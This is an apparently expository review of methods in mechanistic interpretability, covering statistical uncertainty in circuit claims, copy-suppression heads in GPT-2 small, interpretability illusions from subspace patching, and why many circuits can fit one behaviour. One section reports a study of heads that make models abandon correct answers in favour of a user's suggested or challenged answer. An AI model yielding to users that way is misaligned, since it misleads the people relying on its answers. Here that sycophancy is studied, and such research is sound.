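*Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation* (2025) points out that circuit studies seldom report how uncertain their results are. One source of error is choosing heads and measuring their effects on the same prompts. With 144 heads to choose from, some will look important by chance, and the heads with the largest measured effects will usually show smaller effects on new prompts.

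Huang split 200 word-copying prompts in half to avoid choosing and testing heads on the same prompts. The five heads that mattered most in the first half also mattered in the second, where switching off one of them lowered the log-probability of the right word by 0.412 on average. Switching off a random head lowered it by 0.029 on average, and none of 1,000 random sets of heads had as large an effect as the selected set.

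It is less clear whether these heads are specific to copying. They affected copying more than arithmetic, but about 8 percent of random sets of heads showed at least as large a difference. In a rerun with 500 examples, that share rose to 27 percent. Four of the five heads are in the first two layers, so they may do early processing that many tasks need.

A second round of testing can also eliminate most apparent successes. Shan tested 36 combinations of wording, domains and operations. Five passed the first round and three passed the second, but only one passed both. In Eftekharizadeh's study, one model showed a positive effect on the prompts used to choose the design, with an interval from 0.0003 to 0.0035. On the final test prompts, the estimate was slightly negative and the interval included zero.

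Researchers should compare a patch and its control on the same prompts. Suppose the patch raises the logit difference by 2.0 on one prompt and 0.4 on another, while the control raises it by 1.5 on the first and lowers it by 0.1 on the second. Both effects vary a lot between prompts, but the patch's effect is 0.5 higher than the control's on each. Shih and colleagues calculated their intervals by repeatedly resampling their 64 prompts, keeping each prompt's results together.

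Prompts built from the same sentence template aren't fully independent, so using many of them can make a result look more certain than it is. Dahiya and Blondin therefore drew templates first and then prompts within each template. Replacing the outputs of their name-copying heads with averages raised Mary's score relative to John's in all four models, with intervals above zero. When they also required Mary to gain on a third name that was not in the prompt, the interval was above zero in only two of the four models.

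A success rate of zero should also be reported with a confidence interval. Quirke gave Qwen problems of the form (a ± b) × c and added a vector meant to switch the operation inside the brackets. The model gave the other operation's answer in 0 of 32 trials. If the true success rate is p, the chance of 32 failures is (1 − p)³². Setting this to 0.025, as a standard two-sided 95 percent interval does, gives an upper limit of p = 0.109. The experiment therefore rules out a success rate of 30 percent, the benchmark Quirke had set in advance, but not 5 or 10 percent. It gives less information about one of the two switches (addition to subtraction or the reverse), because the added vector hardly affected the model in that case.

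Finally, a patch can raise an answer's score without changing the answer the model gives. Accuracy can miss real effects when a model gets nearly everything right or wrong. GPT-2 small got none of Huang's arithmetic questions right, so its accuracy could not fall, but its log-probabilities still could. Scores, however, can move steadily without affecting what the model says. In one of Quirke's experiments, part of a Qwen head's output raised the log-probability of the source's answer by 0.067, 0.127 and 0.222 at three increasing strengths. Even at full strength, it changed none of the answers on ten prompts chosen because the model was nearly undecided. With only ten prompts, though, the same calculation gives an upper limit of 31 percent on the share of answers changed, so the patch could still change a fair number of close decisions.

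## Trying the description on prompts it was not built from

Testing on new prompts from the same sentence template guards against chance results, but not against a description that fits only that template. In the Mary-and-John prompts, the right answer is always a person's name, appears earlier in the text, and is the word the model is about to predict. Suppose a head lowers the score for Mary. It might lower the scores of people's names, of right answers, or of any word the model is about to repeat, and all three descriptions fit every prompt from the template. Researchers studying how the model picks a name will tend to describe the head in terms of names.

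New prompts help when they separate properties that always occur together in the template. Researchers can test whether names matter by using repeated random tokens, and whether correctness matters by putting a false statement in the text, so that the word the model repeats is wrong. They can also keep the task and change the surrounding text. For example, long filler text blurred the position signal in lists of pairs. A success on new prompts doesn't favour any of the rival descriptions if they all predict the same result.

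### Three descriptions of the same two heads

Researchers have described heads 10.7 and 11.10 in GPT-2 small in three ways after studying them on different prompts. All the studies used the same 117-million-parameter model, so "10.7" and "11.10" refer to the same two heads in each.

Wang and colleagues called the two heads negative name movers because they attend to "Mary" and lower that name's score. A reversed version of the copying test showed that they lower the scores of names in general, with a result of 98 percent compared with 12 percent for an average head. The researchers guessed that the heads make the model's prediction less confident, which limits the loss when it is wrong. They also found that both heads lower the score of the next token in repeated sequences of random tokens. Those sequences contain no particular names to move, so the researchers already suspected that the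 heads had a wider role.

Ortu, Jin and colleagues (2024), in *Competition of Mechanisms*, used prompts that contradict a fact the model knows, such as "Redefine: iPhone was developed by Google. iPhone was developed by". GPT-2 small completed all 10,000 test sentences correctly without the false statement, but when it was included, the model repeated the false word 96 percent of the time. Most of the negative contribution to the false word came from heads 10.7 (33 percent) and 11.10 (37 percent). Removing both heads reduced the share of true answers from 4.13 to 0.65 percent. Multiplying their attention from the last token to the false word by five raised that share to about 50 percent. Ortu and colleagues therefore described the heads as supporting the factual mechanism.

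That fairly describes the heads' effect on these prompts, but they produce it by attending to the false word and lowering its score, not by raising the true word's score. Ortu and colleagues pointed this out themselves, and noted that it agrees with a description another team had already proposed. The disagreement is therefore about whether the heads suppress false words in particular.

The other team was McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2023), in *Copy Suppression*, who studied 10.7 on ordinary web text. They proposed that it works in three steps:

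1. Earlier layers predict a word that already appears in the text. After "All's fair in love and", for example, they predict "love".
2. Head 10.7 detects this prediction and attends to the earlier "love".
3. It lowers the score of "love", which makes the right word, "war", more likely.

Some of the evidence comes from the head's weights, so it doesn't depend on the choice of prompts. For 84.7 percent of the tokens in the vocabulary, when the head attends to a token, that token's score is among the ten that fall most. For 95.7 percent, when the query contains only a prediction of a token, the head attends most to that same token. GPT-2 small uses the same vectors to read tokens in and to predict them, so a head that matches identical tokens might also pass this second test. But the match was much weaker when the researchers replaced the prediction in the query with the token's input representation.

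They then removed everything from the head's direct effect on the output except copy suppression. They kept its contributions only from the 5 percent of earlier tokens that the model was predicting most strongly, and kept only the part that lowered the score of the token in question. To measure what was left, they used the KL divergence, which measures how much one probability distribution differs from another:

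effect explained = 1 − D_kept / D_removed

D_removed is the average divergence from the intact model after mean-ablating the head's direct effect, and D_kept is the divergence when the ablation leaves copy suppression in place. The result was 76.9 percent.

The 76.9 percent figure depends on the measure. The same procedure preserved 82 percent of the head's average effect on the loss, but only 45 percent when the researchers counted the size of every change, helpful or harmful. Head 10.7 had the highest score, but the procedure also preserved more than half of the effect of many other late heads, which makes 76.9 percent less impressive than if they had scored near zero.

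"Copy" is also slightly too narrow. In 42 percent of the cases where head 10.7 attended strongly to a word, that word was among the ten most suppressed tokens but not the most suppressed. In 90 percent of those cases, the most suppressed token was a related form, such as "prison" when the head attended to "prisons". The head therefore also suppresses variants of the word it attends to, although matching words by a shared root or across a change of capitals is a modest kind of abstraction.

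Copy suppression also partly explains why removing the name movers from the Mary-and-John circuit lowered the logit difference by only 5 percent. Without the name movers, the model predicts Mary less strongly, so the two negative heads suppress that prediction less. McDougall and colleagues estimate that these two heads account for 39 percent of the compensation for the missing name movers.

The two heads should compensate for each other for the same reason, since 11.10 has less to suppress once 10.7 has acted. Wang and colleagues' figures fit this. Their circuit had a logit difference of 3.10. Removing only 10.7 raised it to 3.27 and removing only 11.10 raised it to 3.13, but removing both raised it to 4.07.

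### Replacing the false word with the true one

Campregher, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Facts or just Copies?*, tested the disputed point by replacing the false word in the prompts with the true one, which gives "Redefine: iPhone was developed by Apple. iPhone was developed by". Strengthening the heads should make "Apple" less likely if they suppress copying in general, but not if they suppress only false words.

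Strengthening the heads did make the true word less likely. When the researchers multiplied the heads' attention to the stated word by 5, the share of true answers fell below 90 percent, and at 10 it fell below 70 percent. On the original prompts, the same changes had raised the share from 4 percent to 50 and 53 percent. Three comparable heads in Pythia-6.9B gave a similar result, with the share also falling below 70 percent at a factor of 10.

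The table compares the three descriptions on all four kinds of prompt.

| Prompts | Lowers people's names | Suppresses false words | Suppresses copying | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mary and John | Mary falls | no effect | Mary falls | Mary falls |
| Repeated random tokens | no effect | no effect | next token falls | next token falls |
| Text states a false answer | no effect | false answer falls | false answer falls | false answer falls |
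| Text states the true answer | no effect | no effect | true answer falls | true answer falls |

Campregher and colleagues also examined the source of the true answers on the original prompts. In 62 percent of the GPT-2 prompts, the subject of the sentence already contained the right answer, as "Apple Watch" does when the question is who makes it. With the heads' attention multiplied by 10, the model gave the true answer in 71 percent of these prompts but only 23 percent of the others. So about five in six of the true answers came from prompts where the model could copy the answer from the subject. The heads seem to remove the false word without helping the model recall the fact.

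The heads still suppress the false word when the prompt is worded differently. Replacing "Redefine" with nine other openings, such as "Repeat" or "This is true", did not change which answer the heads favoured. Strengthening the heads also raised the number of true answers in all nine combinations of sentence structures that the researchers tried. The number rose from 10 to 3,297 out of 10,000 in the combination that started with the fewest true answers, and from 2,186 to 7,651 in the one that started with the most.

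The true-word test gives weaker evidence about how the heads choose where to attend, because multiplying an attention weight by 10 can have a large effect even if the head normally attends little to the word. Copy suppression predicts that head 10.7 attends more to the stated word when it is true, because the model then predicts that word more confidently, whereas a head that specialised in false words would attend to it less. Comparing the heads' unmodified attention on the two sets of prompts would test these predictions directly.

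The control is also incomplete, because the researchers report it only for prompts with a false word. On those prompts, strengthening random heads in the same layers had little effect at factors up to 10. Some of the fall on true-word prompts could therefore come from disrupting the model in general. When Pythia-6.9B stopped giving the true answer, it mostly answered "the" or "also", which could happen either because the heads suppressed the answer or because the change disrupted the model.

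Copy suppression still looks like the best of the three descriptions, because a single operation accounts for all four kinds of prompt. The evidence is weaker for head 11.10 than for head 10.7, because the detailed evidence from weights is for 10.7 and the true-word test strengthened both heads together. We also can't tell from the description how strongly the heads will act on a given prompt. Campregher and colleagues found that this varied with the kind of answer, such as a place or a language.

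### When both names repeat

New prompts can also test the description of a whole circuit. The Mary-and-John circuit seems to discard the name that repeats, so repeating Mary as well should cause errors. To test this, Wang and colleagues added a sentence about her, such as "Mary had a good day", just before the part where John gives something away. As a control, they made the extra sentence about John instead.

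| Extra sentence | Logit difference | Probability of Mary | John scores higher than Mary |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3.55 | 49% | 0.7% |
| About John | 3.64 | 59% | 0.4% |
| About Mary | 1.23 | 36% | 23.4% |

The control shows that the damage comes from repeating Mary, not from the extra sentence itself. This supports the claim that the model relies on detecting repetition.

But the model also does better than the description implies. If it discarded every repeated name, it would have no basis for preferring Mary, yet it still prefers her more than three quarters of the time. On these prompts, the S-inhibition heads attend to the second Mary as well as the second John. This pattern never occurs on the original prompts, and the researchers did not work out its implications.

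*Adaptive Circuit Behavior and Generalization in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024) tested the original circuit on prompts in which Mary's name appears two or three times. Surprisingly, the circuit did better on them than the full model. This was a side effect of how researchers isolate the circuit. They keep the connections from the second John to the duplicate token heads and ablate those from every other word. The isolated circuit therefore can't detect that Mary's name repeats, so the repetition doesn't stop it from choosing her name.

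The full model detects the repetition using the same heads. When Mary appeared twice, adding ten connections from her second mention brought the circuit's performance closest to the full model's. There were two connections for each of the three duplicate token heads and the two previous token heads they depend on. When she appeared three times, the circuit needed twenty added connections. Neither case required new heads. The description of the heads therefore applies to the new prompts too, but the list of connections was specific to the old ones.

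The added connections show how the model detects the second Mary, but not why it still usually predicts Mary when both names carry a signal. John is always mentioned last in these passages, which might give his signal more weight.

### The same heads in another task

The duplicate token heads also look different when the task changes. *Circuit Component Reuse Across Tasks in Transformer Language Models* (Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick, 2023) compares the Mary-and-John task with questions about coloured objects. It uses GPT-2 Medium because GPT-2 small does badly on the second task. After one worked example, a typical prompt lists a blue pencil, a black necklace and a yellow lighter, then asks what colour the pencil is.

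In both tasks, duplicate token heads and induction heads detect a repeated word, "John" in one and "pencil" in the other. Later heads use this signal to ignore the repeated name in the Mary-and-John task and to find the right part of the list in the coloured-objects task. Both tasks fit the description that the duplicate token and induction heads record that a word has appeared before and where, and that later heads determine how the model uses this. "Ignore this word" would be a reasonable description of the signal based on the first task alone, but it would be wrong for the second.

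The later heads differ between the tasks. In the coloured-objects task, three heads called content gatherers take the place of the S-inhibition heads and pass on which object the question is about. Blocking their attention to the question lowered accuracy from 49.6 to 35 percent, about what the model would get by picking one of the three colours at random. Blocking three random heads from the same layers instead gave an accuracy of 49.9 percent.

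The two circuits share 25 of 32 heads, or 78 percent. Merullo and colleagues also examined a task about comparing years and one about capital cities, and found that only 17 to 25 percent of the components in those circuits also belonged to the first two. So not every pair of tasks has an overlap as high as 78 percent. But the researchers had picked the coloured-objects task because it seemed to need a similar strategy, so the high overlap is weak evidence about how often models reuse circuits.

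The overlap also shrinks in larger models. The tasks share five of their ten most important heads in GPT-2 Large and none in GPT-2 XL, although many of the important heads in both models still copy words into the output. A description of what the heads do may therefore still apply to a new model or task that uses different heads.

The researchers also used what they had learned from the first task to improve the model's performance on the second. GPT-2 Medium always outputs one of the three listed colours, but often the wrong one, and its S-inhibition heads spread their attention over all three. When the researchers forced these heads and one negative mover head to attend only to the two wrong colours, accuracy rose from 49.6 to 93.7 percent.

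That number is weaker evidence than it seems, because the researchers' intervention gave the heads information about which colours were wrong. The negative mover lowers the score of whatever it attends to, and intervening on that head alone gave 78.1 percent. The mover heads' response is better evidence. Their attention to the wrong colours fell by 8.7 percentage points on average, while their attention to the right colour rose by 2.7 points. This is the change expected from the Mary-and-John circuit, and it happened on prompts with no people's names.

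### One set of heads for many kinds of cue

*Many Biases, One Circuit*, from October 2026, makes a broader claim about a single set of heads. It studies multiple-choice questions that a model answers correctly until the prompt includes a cue towards a wrong option. There were four main kinds of cue:

- a user's suggestion, such as "I think the answer is B"
- a fake earlier answer attributed to the model
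- an irrelevant fact about the wrong option
- an example in which the same question has the wrong answer

For questions where the cue had changed the model's answer, the researchers replaced the outputs of eight heads at the last token with their values from the same question without the cue. This restored the right answer in 69 to 92 percent of cases across three models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. Doing the same with random sets of eight heads restored it in at most 8 percent.

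To test whether the heads depend on the kind of cue, the researchers selected heads using three kinds and tested them on the fourth. The selected heads reversed 81 to 98 percent of the changed answers in Llama-3.1-8B and 60 to 75 percent in Gemma-2-9B, while random sets of heads reversed 1 to 6 percent on average. This is good evidence that the heads respond to something the four cues share. The evidence is less clear for larger models, since the top eight heads in a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model reversed only 44 percent.

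The cues may share only that they lead the model to a particular option, and the heads might carry the letter the model is about to give, whatever the reason. The patch can't rule this out, because the replacement activations come from a run that ends in the right answer and could bring in its letter. Random heads are a poor control, since most heads don't carry a letter. A better control would list the options in a different order in the source prompt. If the patch only removes the cue's influence, the model should return to the right option, but if it brings in a letter, the model should choose whichever option has that letter in the patched prompt.

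The results outside ordinary multiple choice are mixed:

| Test | Gemma-2-2b | Llama-3.1-8B | Random heads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cue gives the wrong option's text instead of its letter | 20% | 15% | 3.7% and 0.3% on average |
| Open trivia questions | 15.6% | 7.1% | up to 7.1% and 5.4% |
| User challenges a correct answer | 75% | 44% | up to 3.4% |

Each figure is the share of changed answers that the patch reversed. The heads clearly matter when a user challenges an answer. On open trivia questions in the Llama model, however, patching them reverses barely more answers than patching random heads. These results support a description of the heads that applies across multiple-choice prompts, but not one that covers sycophancy as a whole.

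The roles within the circuit are also uncertain. The researchers call some heads readers, because they attend mostly to the letter of the suggested option, and others writers, because they affect the answer but mostly attend elsewhere. In Gemma-2-2b, patching three readers reversed 17 of 76 changed answers, but only 1 when the researchers held the writers at their original outputs, which suggests that the readers act through the writers. The writers also pass on the effects of other heads, since patching three random heads from the same layers reversed 10 answers, but only 3 with the writers held fixed.

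The study also includes a test similar to the one that replaced a false word with a true one. In Gemma-2-2b, cutting attention to a suggested wrong answer by 90 percent removed 75 percent of the wrong answers that the suggestion had added. Making the same cut for a suggested right answer removed 76 percent of the accuracy that the suggestion had added. This intervention changed attention in every layer, so it doesn't show what the selected heads do on their own. But it suggests that the model follows right and wrong suggestions in much the same way, and that "bias" describes the effect of the wrong ones.

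## Reading results when several descriptions pass or none does

Outside ordinary multiple choice, patching the heads for misleading cues reversed between 7 and 75 percent of the changed answers. Many patching results are partial like this. The percentage alone doesn't show whether a description is wrong, incomplete, or true of only some prompts.

### Partial effects

Suppose a description predicts that a patch will change the logit difference by 4, and the average change is 2. There are at least three possible explanations:

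- The description holds for only some inputs.
- The patch leaves out heads that carry part of the signal.
- The model combines several mechanisms, and the description covers only one of them.

Researchers can start by looking at the effects on individual prompts. If the logit difference changes by 4 on half the prompts and by 0 on the rest, the description probably holds for only some inputs. They should then look for what the failures have in common and use it to predict which new prompts will fail. They should also check that the successes include swaps that ought to change the answer, unlike the swaps between English-speaking cities.

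If the logit difference changes by about 2 on every prompt, researchers can patch more heads, up to the whole residual stream at the same position. A change of 4 would mean that the original patch had left out some heads. If the change is still 2, the rest of the signal may be at another position, or the model may be combining mechanisms. Prompts for which each mechanism predicts a different answer can reveal a mixture, as they did for the three mechanisms that retrieve paired words.

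In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) found an extreme case of missing heads in the Mary-and-John task. They used distributed alignment search to learn a single direction that holds the position of the repeated name, and measured interchange intervention accuracy for swaps along it. Accuracy was about 70 percent in the residual stream after layer 8 of GPT-2 small, but 0 in each single head of layer 8, including the S-inhibition heads 8.6 and 8.10. Those two heads together scored less than 20 percent, and the layer's whole attention output scored about 48 percent. When the researchers left out one head at a time, accuracy fell most without 8.6 or 8.10, so these heads do matter.

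A head that scores 0 may still carry information, because it may shift the logit difference without changing the answer. Groups of heads may score higher partly because a direction learned across more heads has more adjustable parameters. Comparing these groups with equally large groups of other heads on new prompts would show how much of the increase comes from the extra parameters.

When no description predicts the result, the model's actual answers are often the best clue. In lists of 20 pairs, for example, answers from neighbouring groups suggested that the position signal was blurred. If the patch changes nothing, the answers give no such clue, and researchers need a positive control to check that the test could have detected an effect.

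### Heads that seem not to matter

If removing a head changes very little, the head may be idle, or other heads may be compensating for its loss. For example, when researchers removed all the name movers in GPT-2 small, the logit difference fell by only 5 percent because backup heads compensated and suppression by the negative name movers weakened.

A total can be small even when one contribution to it is large, as these invented numbers illustrate. Each column gives the amount a group of heads adds to the logit difference.

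| | Name movers | Backup heads | Negative name movers | Logit difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intact model | 3.0 | 0.2 | −1.2 | 2.0 |
| Name movers removed | 0 | 2.1 | −0.2 | 1.9 |
| Name movers removed, other heads held fixed | 0 | 0.2 | −1.2 | −1.0 |

In the second row, the logit difference falls by 5 percent. In the third row, the other heads keep their original outputs and can't compensate, so the logit difference falls by the full 3.0 that the name movers contributed.

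Holding the other heads fixed works for heads that write directly to the output. For a head that acts through later heads, it would block the effect researchers want to measure. They can instead remove the suspected backup heads along with that head, or insert the head's output into a run where the behaviour fails and see whether the behaviour returns. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* calls this problem overdetermination, because each of several routes is sufficient on its own.

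A backup head's contribution can also be overestimated. Removing the head may greatly reduce performance once the name movers are gone, but this is evidence of what it can do when other heads are missing. Researchers need to measure its contribution to an ordinary run separately.

### A strong effect through an unused path

A patch can produce exactly the predicted answer without changing anything the model normally uses. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) shows how this can happen when researchers patch one direction within an activation instead of the whole activation.

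Here is a simplified version of their example. A network outputs whatever number it receives, and the number reaches the output by a direct route. The network also has a side layer with two units:

- Unit 1 copies the input, but nothing later in the network reads it.
- Unit 2 is always 0. If it had another value, the network would add twice that value to the output.

With an input of 1, the side layer's activation is (1, 0) and the output is 1. With an input of 5, they are (5, 0) and 5. Patching the whole side layer from the second run into the first changes the activation to (5, 0), but the output is still 1. This is correct because the layer plays no part in the computation.

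Now suppose researchers patch only the direction halfway between the two units, v = (1, 1)/√2. For a receiving activation a and a source activation b, the patch is:

patched activation = a + ((b − a) · v) v

The difference b − a is (4, 0). Its component along v is 4/√2, and multiplying this by v gives (2, 2). The patched activation is (3, 2), so the output is 1 + 2 × 2 = 5. We would expect the same output if v held the input, but here the difference between the runs came from unit 1, which has no effect on the output, and the patch worked through unit 2, which never varies in ordinary runs. Makelov and colleagues call the direction of unit 1 causally disconnected and that of unit 2 dormant.

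To check for this, they remove the disconnected part of the direction and patch along what remains. In the example, only unit 2 remains. It is 0 in both runs, so the patch now has no effect.

They found a similar pattern in GPT-2 small. They used distributed alignment search to learn two directions for the position of the repeated name, one in the hidden activations of the layer 8 MLP and one in the residual stream after that layer. The first measure is the percentage of the logit difference that a patch removes. Above 100 percent, the wrong name has the higher logit on average, which is the intended effect of the patch.

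| What the patch moves | Logit difference removed | Answers changed |
|---|---|---|
| All hidden units of the MLP | −8% | 0% |
| Learned direction in the MLP | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| The same, without its disconnected part | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| Whole residual stream | 123.6% | 54.8% |
| Learned direction in the residual stream | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| The same, without its disconnected part | 127.5% | 63.1% |

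The learned direction in the MLP had a large effect even though patching the whole MLP slightly helped the model. This is a warning sign but not proof, because the direction in the residual stream also had a larger effect than patching the whole stream. But the residual-stream direction kept most of its effect without its disconnected part, while the MLP direction lost most of its effect.

Many directions in an MLP layer's hidden activations can be disconnected from its output. In GPT-2 small, each MLP layer has 3,072 hidden units but outputs only 768 numbers, so at least 2,304 dimensions have no effect on the output. Attention heads should have fewer disconnected directions, since each head expands 64 numbers to 768 and its output matrix need not discard any of them. Some directions in a head's output could still have no effect on later layers, so heads are worth checking for disconnected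 directions too.

### What remains in dispute

Wu and colleagues accept that such patches occur but object to calling them illusions. Their main argument uses the original version of the toy network, where the direct route is a third unit in the same layer. Patching unit 3 is clearly legitimate, but a change in unit 2 can cancel a change in unit 3, so part of unit 3's direction counts as disconnected. When they removed that part, patching from 5 into 1 gave 1.8 instead of 5. The legitimate direction kept only 20 percent of its effect, so it would fail the check.

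This result depends on whether the direction is rescaled after part of it is removed. Wu and colleagues used the direction at its shorter length. Makelov and colleagues define a patch for directions of length one, and rescaling the shortened direction to that length brings the output back to 5. However, the illusory direction also gives 5 after the same removal and rescaling, because this network has one output and only one direction in the layer can affect it. We therefore can't tell from this three-unit toy network whether the check works.

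Wu and colleagues also consider the evidence from GPT-2 weak. The MLP direction changed only 4.2 percent of answers, and they regard this as a failure to find any relevant structure. They point out that lowering a name's probability from 50.5 to 50.25 percent would halve the logit difference without changing anything important. That seems less of a concern here, because the original logit difference was about 3.5 and several components in this circuit contribute to the answer. Their criticism of another experiment on recalling facts is stronger. Makelov and colleagues learned each direction from a single pair of facts and tested it on the same pair, so it might not have worked for any other facts.

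The remaining disagreement is about how to describe a layer like the two-unit one. Patching it along (1, 1)/√2 raises the output by 4 and patching it along (1, −1)/√2 lowers the output by 4, so one could say the layer holds the input in two directions whose effects cancel. Makelov and colleagues consider this implausible for GPT-2, because their results suggest that every MLP layer between two communicating components would probably contain such a pair. Wu and colleagues would treat a well-supported case as a discovery about the model's hidden structure.

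Méloux and colleagues suggest that the answer depends on what the explanation is for. A direction that reliably changes the output is useful for controlling a model under either account, but it is weak evidence of what a circuit computes in an ordinary run if the layer that contains it normally contributes nothing.

### Several descriptions that all fit

Méloux and colleagues also counted how many explanations can pass the same tests. In their small exclusive-or network, 85 circuits reproduced the answers perfectly. Each circuit had an average of 535.8 interpretations as a sequence of logic gates, or 45,543 in total. The researchers then started from two algorithms for exclusive-or and searched the network for their intermediate steps. They found that 159 ways of matching steps to neurons had perfect interchange intervention accuracy, including some for each algorithm.

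One neuron can support several interpretations. Suppose its activation is 0 when both inputs are false, 1 when one is true, and 2 when both are true. If researchers count any activation above 0.5 as "true", the neuron computes "or". If they set the threshold at 1.5, it computes "and". Both descriptions are accurate, and each fits into a different account of the layers after it.

When the researchers widened the hidden layers from two neurons to five, the median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000. Preferring simpler explanations did not narrow these to one. Training a network to compute several logic gates at once reduced the number, at least up to four gates, perhaps because the network had less spare capacity.

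These totals overstate the disagreement about what the network computes, because the same algorithm found in two places counts as two explanations. Exclusive-or also has only four possible inputs, whereas a language model can always be given new prompts that might separate the candidates. Still, the problem extends beyond logic gates. In a larger network that distinguished handwritten zeros from ones, the researchers found 3,209 valid circuits in the last few layers alone.

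When several descriptions pass, researchers can still report what the descriptions have in common. For example, in all of them a head might carry information about the repeated name, even though the form of that information differs.

### Mappings flexible enough to fit anything

Distributed alignment search rotates a network's activations before swapping them. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) examines what happens when a more flexible function φ replaces the rotation. The procedure applies φ to the activations from both runs, swaps some of the resulting coordinates, and applies the inverse of φ to recover an ordinary activation.

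They proved that, under fairly weak assumptions, some choice of φ will make any network match any algorithm perfectly. The assumptions include that every input produces a different activation and that the later layers can produce every possible output. φ can then work like a lookup table and do the computation that researchers were hoping to find in the network. Because the activation identifies the input, φ can convert the activation into whatever values the algorithm needs, and φ's inverse can pick an activation that leads to the required output.

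Sutter and colleagues also showed this in practice. When φ was flexible, language models with random weights reached 100 percent interchange intervention accuracy on the Mary-and-John task. These models had learned nothing, so the score could not be evidence of a learned algorithm. The task's algorithm also fitted the smallest trained Pythia models, even though those models can't do the task. As training progressed, a simpler φ was enough for a perfect score. This suggests that the complexity of φ is informative, but there is no principled way to decide how much to allow.

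One response is to allow only linear mappings, such as rotations, which avoid the problem. But this assumes that the network stores the relevant information linearly, and Sutter and colleagues cite evidence that networks store some information in other ways. A linear search could therefore miss a real mechanism.

Another response is to fit a mapping on many examples and test it on others, as Wu and colleagues insist. This guards against a mapping that has memorised its examples, but a flexible enough mapping might learn to do the task itself and pass on new prompts too. Researchers can check for this by fitting the same kind of mapping to an untrained copy of the network. If the score is just as high, it is not evidence of anything the network learned. Patching a head's complete output avoids the problem because there is no mapping to fit.

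### Different circuits for the same behaviour

Repeated searches often find different circuits for the same behaviour. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, from June 2026, tested whether such circuits compute different things. The researchers searched five Pythia models for connections that help copy a token from earlier in a random sequence. In each model, they ran three searches for each of four levels of token frequency and three for a mixture, which produced 75 circuits in total.

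In the largest model, only 21 to 27 percent of the connections appeared in all three runs for the same frequency. Yet across the five models, a circuit from one run was 99 to 102 percent as accurate on another run's prompts as on its own. The circuits for rare and common tokens also looked different, so the researchers added the connections that appeared for only one frequency to a core shared by all the circuits. These connections improved accuracy on the other frequencies by 81 to 97 percent as much as on the original one, so they were useful but hardly specific to the frequency for which they were selected.

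These results are informative only if the tests can detect different computations. As a positive control, the researchers trained small transformers to answer in two ways. After one cue, the model had to copy a token from the prompt. After the other, it had to ignore the rest of the prompt except the final token and look up that token's partner in a memorised table. In six of the models, removing attention heads from the later layers damaged copying but not the memorised answers, and removing the MLPs from those layers did the opposite.

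On these six models, the same procedure clearly separated the two routes. Circuits for the same route worked almost perfectly on one another's prompts, with a transfer ratio of 0.999. Connections specific to one route gave no benefit on the other, with a transfer score of −0.056, where 1 would mean an equal benefit. This control shows that the tests can detect a difference as large as the one between copying from a prompt and recalling a memorised table, but they might miss a subtler one, such as whether a circuit matches one earlier token or three.

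The researchers also swapped the residual stream between prompts with rare and common tokens. In all but the smallest model, the output followed the source prompt at least 94 percent of the time. This is weaker evidence that the computations are the same, because the swaps were in the last quarter of the layers, where the stream may already hold the finished answer.

A search can also select heads that have little effect on their own. In *Circuit Claims Depend on What Is Extracted and How It Is Compared*, Sheng and Fu (2026) trained transformers to predict the next step of short logical proofs. For each of nine tasks, they selected the ten heads with the most connections in the extracted circuits, making 90 selections in total. They then patched each of the model's 1,024 heads separately and listed the 100 with the largest effects on each task. In an ordinary model, 32 of the 90 selections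 were on these lists. In a model with 75 percent of its weights forced to zero, 39 were. Random selection would give about 9.

The two methods agree far more often than chance would predict, but most of the selected heads were not among the top 100. This doesn't mean either method is wrong, because a head with many connections may have little effect, and patching one head at a time may miss a head that has a backup. The figure of 9 is also fairly easy to beat, since the selected heads were concentrated in certain layers.

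Sheng and Fu found that an arbitrary tie-breaking rule could also make the heads selected in two models appear to agree. They compared the two lists of heads by dividing the number of heads on both lists by the number on either list, so identical lists would score 1. The average score was 0.666 for one set of prompts. But many heads had equal numbers of connections, and the code had broken ties in both models by head number. With random tie-breaking, the score fell to 0.028.

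Two models could get this low score even if they compute the same thing, because heads in the same layer have no natural order and equivalent heads could be numbered differently in each model. To compare the computations, researchers would have to test what the heads do.

### Choosing the next test

Each result in the table supports a limited conclusion and suggests what to test next.

| Result | Conclusion it permits | Next test |
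|---|---|---|
| Full effect on some prompts, none on others | The description may hold for some inputs | Predict which new prompts will fail, then run them |
| Similar partial effect on every prompt | The patch moves part of what determines the answer | Patch more heads, then use prompts for which the possible mechanisms predict different answers |
| Removing a head changes little | The model can manage without this head | Hold other heads fixed, or remove likely backups too |
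| One direction has a strong effect, but the whole activation has little | The direction can control the output | Remove the direction's disconnected part and patch again |
| Several descriptions pass | The evidence supports what they have in common | Find a swap for which they predict different results |
| A fitted mapping scores highly | The mapping and the network together can reproduce the algorithm | Restrict the mapping, use new inputs, and fit it to an untrained copy |
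| Two searches find different circuits | The searches selected different components | Test each circuit on the other's prompts, with a positive control |
| Selected heads have little effect one at a time | No single head is essential on these prompts | Patch the heads as a group and compare with random groups from the same layers |
| No description predicts the result | Each description fails for the chosen activations | Examine the model's answers, try other layers and positions, and run a positive control |
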